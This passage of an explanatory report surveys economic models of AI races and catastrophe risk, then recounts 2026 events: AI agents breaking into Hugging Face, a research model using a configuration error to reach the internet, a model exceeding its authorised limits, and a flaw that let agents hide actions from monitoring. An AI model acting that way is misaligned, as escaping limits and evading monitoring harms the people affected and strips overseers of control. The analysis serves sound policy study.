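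It is harder for a leader to keep the best equipment to itself when its rivals use the same suppliers, because cloud companies profit from selling to several developers. But when computing power is scarce, a supplier may sell it to whichever developer pays most.

Limits on chips and power can slow the leader too. If its AI researchers suggest ten times as many experiments but it has enough computers to run only twice as many, most have to wait. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Local opposition to data centres led companies to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall caused by such limits unlikely, because it has seen no sign of progress flattening.

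Public comparisons in early 2026 showed little sign that any company was far ahead. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute, reports ratings based on people's votes between pairs of AI answers. In March, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other. With a gap that small, people would prefer the leader's answer only about 53% of the time. These ratings came before most of the increase in AI-led research at Anthropic, so they can't show whether that increase will widen the gap.

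### What could help a leader pull away

Public ratings also leave out models that companies use only internally. A developer can use such a model to work on its successor, and rivals can't copy it through distillation.

A company that keeps a model internal gives up sales, but the computing power that would have served customers may be worth more in research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

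As in the two-stage patent race, followers that don't know about the leader's progress may also keep spending, in this case until the leader releases a product they can't match.

Higher revenue could widen a leader's advantage in time as well as in ability. Suppose a leader earns 60, a follower earns 40, and each spends half its revenue on research computing. When the follower reaches the leader's current level, it will have only two thirds as much computing as the leader had at that level, so it will take longer to make the next advance. If better models then bring in more customers, the difference will grow.

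But AI companies don't have to rely on revenue. Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors' expectations largely determine how much these companies can spend. Revenue is therefore most likely to create a lasting lead if investors become less willing to fund companies that are behind, because those companies would then have to pay for computing from their own sales.

### Why a government may spend more as it falls behind

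A growing lead may discourage a rival company from investing but prompt a government that fears for its security to invest. Suppose a government would have to spend 40 to try to catch up. When the gap is small, it expects to lose 50 if it stays behind, and it has an even chance of catching up. Its expected return is 25, so it doesn't invest. When the gap is large, it could lose 300 if it stays behind. Even if its chance of catching up has fallen to 20%, its expected return is 60, so it invests.

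The Soviet Union expanded its bomb programme after Hiroshima for much the same reason. But a frightened government can't always make up for a difference in resources. In Sytsma's most extreme case, a leader with 100 times the follower's income could spend a tenth of its own income on hardware each year, or ten times the follower's entire income. A government that expects to fall that far behind has a strong reason to act sooner, by spending more or by trying to slow the leader.

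### American export controls and China's response

The United States, whose companies have the strongest models, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower restricts the leader, so the success rates in the table don't measure how well the American controls work.

Controls on chips could matter more as AI does more of the research. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its main internal research platform, according to The Business Times. A country with half as many chips could run roughly half as many agents and would have less computing power left to test their ideas.

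The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips. Suppose it would cost a Chinese company 40 to design a chip. If its customers can buy better American chips, it might expect to earn 30 and decide not to try. If they can't, it might expect to earn 100. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued against the controls on similar grounds, although his company also loses sales because of them. In May 2024, the Chinese government set up a third national fund for the chip industry, worth about $47 billion.

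DeepSeek's R1 showed that Chinese developers could get close to the best American models despite the controls on advanced chips. In the shorter article, Sytsma argues that China could also gain an economic advantage without the best models, because it has shown that it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale. If wide use matters more than frontier research, the controls may be necessary but won't be enough to preserve an American lead. But China also needs chips to run AI across its economy, so the controls could slow deployment too.

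China has also tried to restrict American supplies. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, though neither is the main material in AI processors. Many observers saw the requirement as retaliation for the American rules.

Secrecy makes these decisions harder for both governments. If companies don't release their most capable models, each government has to guess how much those models speed up the other side's research. The United States kept worrying about a German bomb long after Germany had decided not to build one. A government that overestimates its rival's AI could likewise spend heavily to catch up with a lead that doesn't exist.

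## AI races with a shared danger and the slowdowns of 2026

A company that loses an ordinary race keeps whatever it had before. A race for advanced AI could end worse for the losers, because a system that escaped its developer's control could harm everyone. This danger gives every company, ahead or behind, a reason to slow down, but each would prefer its rivals to slow down first.

### Taking fewer precautions to finish sooner

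*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can finish sooner by being less careful. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first advanced AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

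A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 1. To win, the follower must choose a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.8, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.5, and it prefers that chance of success to a defeat worth nothing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the follower could not win even by taking no precautions. The leader then wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

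If enmity were only 0.5, losing would matter less to the follower, and the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6. A leader that was 1 or more ahead could take every precaution even at full enmity. In this model, a large early lead makes the race safer because the follower can no longer catch up by skipping precautions.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set at 2. It shows the chance of disaster.

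| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own or their rivals' skill. Two teams that know nothing about either team's skill each have an even chance of winning. If one gave up 0.01 of safety, its chance of winning and its chance of causing a disaster would each rise by half a percentage point. At full enmity, where a team considers losing as bad as a disaster, it would gain nothing from the change. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When everyone's skill is public, even a strong team takes risks if its closest rival is nearly as strong.

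Skill also has to matter enough, because if μ were 1 instead of 2, two teams with full enmity and no information would face a 50% chance of disaster. Secrecy can raise the risk. With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% if every team's skill is public and 56% if each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement.

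Every team in this model chooses its safety level once and then races to the end, whereas a real company can also stop partway or wait to see what its rivals do.

### How far two rivals go before they stop

*Racing to Ruin*, by Andrew Koh and Drew Fudenberg (who also worked on the 1983 patent race model), describes a race between two companies that each decide when to stop advancing their technology. Until they stop, both advance at the same speed. Each company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. At each moment that the frontier advances, there is some chance of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

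A company continues development as long as the proportional gain in its profit exceeds the hazard rate. If another month of development would raise all its future profits by 2% but carry a 1% chance of losing them, the company should continue. If the gain were only 0.5%, it should stop.

Suppose a company's profit is its technology multiplied by its share of the two companies' combined technology. With technology t and a rival at u, it earns t × t/(t + u). Going further raises that profit at a proportional rate of

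2/t − 1/(t + u).

Both companies start just above zero and advance by 1 a year, and the hazard rate is 0.1 a year. If the rival had never developed anything, the rate of gain would be 1/t, which falls to the hazard rate at t = 10. If the rival is level, the rate of gain is 1.5/t, which falls to the hazard rate at t = 15. When the companies see each other's decisions immediately, the one that goes furthest must stop somewhere between 10 and 15.

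A company gains more by continuing when its rival is level with it, because it increases its share as well as improving its technology. Two companies that could sign a binding agreement would both stop after 10 years, since each would earn t/2, which grows at a rate of 1/t. If they continue to year 15, the extra five years carry a 39% chance of disaster.

The companies don't go past 15 because at that point either can safely stop first. Its rival will see it stop and will stop too, since a company that continued alone would gain less than 10% a year while facing a 10% hazard. Before 15, a company can't be sure that its rival would also stop. If one stopped at 8, the other would continue to about 13.7.

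Research costs nothing in this model, so a follower, unlike one in the 1983 model, has no reason to quit just because it is behind.

### Noticing that a rival has stopped

In practice, a rival may take a while to notice that a company has stopped. Until then, the rival keeps gaining ground and the danger continues.

Here is an example for a different kind of market covered by the paper. Racing raises a company's own profit by 30% a year, and its rival's progress cuts that profit by 20% a year. The hazard rate is 0.4 a year, and the companies discount future profit at 20% a year. Since 0.4 is more than 0.3, each company would rather stop if the other stopped too. But according to the paper's formula, they may still race until disaster strikes if they take longer on average to notice than

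(0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.3) = 5 years.

Stopping together is also an equilibrium in that case, so a long delay makes an endless race possible without making it certain. If the average delay is under five years, at least one company eventually stops and the other follows. Each would still like the other to go first, so they may race on for a while. Under some further conditions, the paper shows that this extra time shrinks in proportion to the delay. (Those conditions don't hold in the earlier example, where a rival's progress does less and less harm as both companies advance.)

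Five years is a long time not to notice a rival's decision, but General Groves needed almost three years to be sure that Germany had decided not to build an atomic bomb.

Distrust is harder to overcome than delay. Suppose each company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival would never stop, whatever the danger, and the other numbers stay the same.

| Average time to notice a stop | What happens between two companies that are both willing to stop |
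|---|---|
| 4 years | They may stop together at an agreed time, or race until disaster |
| 2 years | They always race until disaster |
| 1 year | They stop with a probability of at least 68% |

Faster news can make things worse by making companies more willing to wait for proof. A company that has agreed to stop on a certain date can keep racing until it sees that its rival has stopped. If news takes four years to arrive, waiting for proof is too dangerous. If it takes two years, waiting is worth the risk, so the agreement collapses. If it takes one year, a company can risk stopping first, because a willing rival will soon follow.

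If each company thought there was less than a 20% chance that its rival was willing to stop, neither would ever stop, even if they could notice a stop instantly.

### When a shared danger slows nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared risk of disaster may not slow the race at all. Suppose a company is certain that its rival will release an advanced AI, and that either company's system would have a 20% chance of ruining both. If the company releases first, it has an 80% chance of winning the prize, and if it waits, it has an 80% chance of getting nothing. The chance of ruin is 20% either way, so it doesn't affect the decision, however terrible the ruin would be.

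The difference from *Racing to Ruin* is whether a company can influence its rival. In that paper, a company that stops can get its rival to stop too, which ends the danger. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the winner takes everything, so a company that holds back only hands the prize to its rival. Tan proposes sharing the prize or making the developer pay for the harm it causes.

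Stopping also does less good if existing systems remain dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* considers a danger that continues after development ends, so stopping only keeps it from growing. If the hazard rate is 0.1 a year and rising by 0.01 a year, and the discount rate is 0.1, a company continues until its proportional gain falls to 5% a year, rather than the 10% at which it would stop if stopping ended the danger. If the danger is high but no longer growing, a company never has a reason to stop.

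Some companies may delay a release out of self-interest. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies deciding when to release similar AI systems. If one releases early, both find out whether such systems are safe, so each may prefer to let the other take the risk. They may then release later than would be best for their combined profits. But if they can test their systems accurately before release, they have less to learn from each other, and the advantage of being first can lead both to release too early. The model lets a company withdraw an unsafe product, so it fits ordinary failures better than a disaster that ends the industry.

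### Why a follower may race while the leader waits

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies can speed up, slow down, or pause and later resume at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than the fastest possible AI development. The danger depends on how far the leader's system is ahead of what safety research can handle.

The paper describes a strategy in which the leader pauses once it gets too far ahead of safety research and waits for either the research or its rival to catch up. The follower always develops as fast as it can, because it adds no danger until it reaches the frontier. If the follower and safety research have both caught up, the two companies continue at the pace of that research. The shared danger therefore holds back the leader and gives the follower a chance to close the gap, which is the opposite of the discouragement effect.

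Suppose two evenly matched companies would each increase their profit by 20% a year by racing. Safety research advances at half their top speed, so slowing to its pace would cut their profit growth to 10% a year but remove the danger. Both would then be better off slowing down if racing carried a hazard rate above 0.1 a year.

That doesn't guarantee the companies will pace themselves. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. At an intermediate level, both are equilibria, and which one the companies settle on may depend on what each expects of the other. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the danger is high. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, and hidden progress inside companies makes it harder.

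### How much a common rule could slow the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and slowing down together. The model begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A disaster at any of them destroys what all three could earn.

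| Case | Share of computing spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| They race, and speed matters half as much for winning | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| They race, and speed matters twice as much for winning | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

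The figures in the row for three racing companies are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies would use half their computing power for capability research, and calculated that for them to do so, a one-year lead would have to multiply a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Nobody has measured that effect in the real AI industry.

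The last two rows of the table show that if speed mattered half as much, the companies would slow down a great deal without any rule. The model shows how fierce competition would have to be to produce the assumed race, but not whether competition is that fierce.

Gan's assumption of 50% is easier to compare with reality. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent about two thirds of its computing budget on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. This is roughly in line with Gan's assumption, but it includes safety research and everyday internal use, and Anthropic is only one company.

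The companies race because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates, but gets the whole benefit of a better chance at the prize. In Gan's model, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay would reduce the total hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. More than nine tenths of that difference comes from the contest for the prize. Gan inferred the strength of that contest from the assumed research share.

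A common rule would almost halt capability research while safety research continued. It would be best for the companies' combined profits, but customers would wait more than four years longer for the most advanced AI, and the model leaves out their loss from waiting. The case for such a rule is also weaker if AI is less dangerous than the scenario assumes. When Gan started from a 25% chance of disaster, a common rule lowered it to about 4%.

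If only one of the three companies cut its capability research to 0.06%, the others would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of disaster would fall to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. If the prize is small compared with what every surviving company earns anyway, the others instead respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

Companies could also slow down if they published all their discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. Open-weight releases, such as DeepSeek's R1, disclose much less than that. Publishing discoveries would also help foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

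### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said in August that it had temporarily slowed down to improve its security and monitoring. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

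According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), right after the break-in OpenAI had also stopped some internal use of its frontier models in settings where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. By 26 August it had resumed some smaller training runs. OpenAI later said the pause had not halted all research.

In September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release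 of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during security tests.

Both companies stopped some work when it became too dangerous, as the models predict, but much of the danger was to the companies themselves. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits or driven away customers, so each company had a good reason to fix its security even if its rivals did nothing. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would stop to reduce a danger that mostly threatens others.

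The pauses were also short. The median model at the top of Epoch AI's index stayed there for about seven weeks, so an 11-day pause in training would usually use up less than a quarter of a leader's time in front. OpenAI gave up sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could keep working on later models, and it released GPT-6.2 that autumn.

Tan predicts that smaller disasters will serve as warnings but fail to slow the race. OpenAI slowed down after the break-in, though only for weeks. This brief slowdown fits Tan's prediction about the race as a whole, but a company that had fixed a security problem would also have resumed work.

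OpenAI's September pause also shows how late news of a restart can arrive. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that relied on that announcement would have thought the pause lasted 33 days, three times its actual length. If the rival had slowed down in response, it would have lost ground for three weeks without knowing it.

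Outside reviewers can learn more than rivals do. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

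### Calls to slow down together

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said an agreement would be very hard to enforce, according to *Racing to Ruin*.

In September, Amodei went further and called for pacing, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than companies could, to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

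These statements fit a race in which each company would slow down if the others did. But a company gives up very little by publicly supporting a joint slowdown, and a leader would benefit from slower rivals whether or not it cared about the danger. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies.

The design of a rule would affect followers more than leaders. If every company had to develop at the same reduced speed, followers would stay behind for as long as the rule lasted. They would have more reason to accept a rule that restrained only companies at the frontier, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The leader would be less keen on that rule because accepting it would mean giving up its lead.

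On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers of protection:

- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

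The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, it would not slow the race, because a company would still gain just as much from being early. Extra safety work could speed the race up. If companies used 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, they would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of disaster would still fall from 75% to 54%, but under a common rule with the same share for safety it would be 4%.

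The outside auditors could be useful because companies need to know whether their rivals have slowed down, and an auditor with access to one company's computing records could tell the others. However, the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, and companies that tried to agree on a speed might violate competition law. The accord also covers only American companies, so its audits provide no information about DeepSeek or other Chinese developers.

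### Whether rivals slowed down

Public evidence from the second half of 2026 suggests that OpenAI's rivals mostly carried on. Google was training Gemini 4 in July, the largest technology companies' spending plans for the year were higher in October than in January, and DeepSeek updated its latest model less than three weeks after OpenAI restarted training.

This doesn't mean that rivals took advantage of OpenAI's pauses to speed up. An 11-day pause could hardly have changed budgets that rivals had set months earlier. Some of the work behind an autumn release would also have come before OpenAI's September pause, since models are trained before they are released. Anthropic's pause doesn't show that it was following OpenAI's example either, because Anthropic had its own security failures to fix.

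A company could slow down for months before its customers noticed, because it could keep releasing models it had already trained. It could also announce a pause in one kind of training and use the spare computers for another. To measure its real speed, outsiders would need to know how much computing power it uses for capability research each week. Anthropic's share-sale documents come closest to providing this, but they give only half-year totals, so a pause of several weeks could easily go unnoticed.
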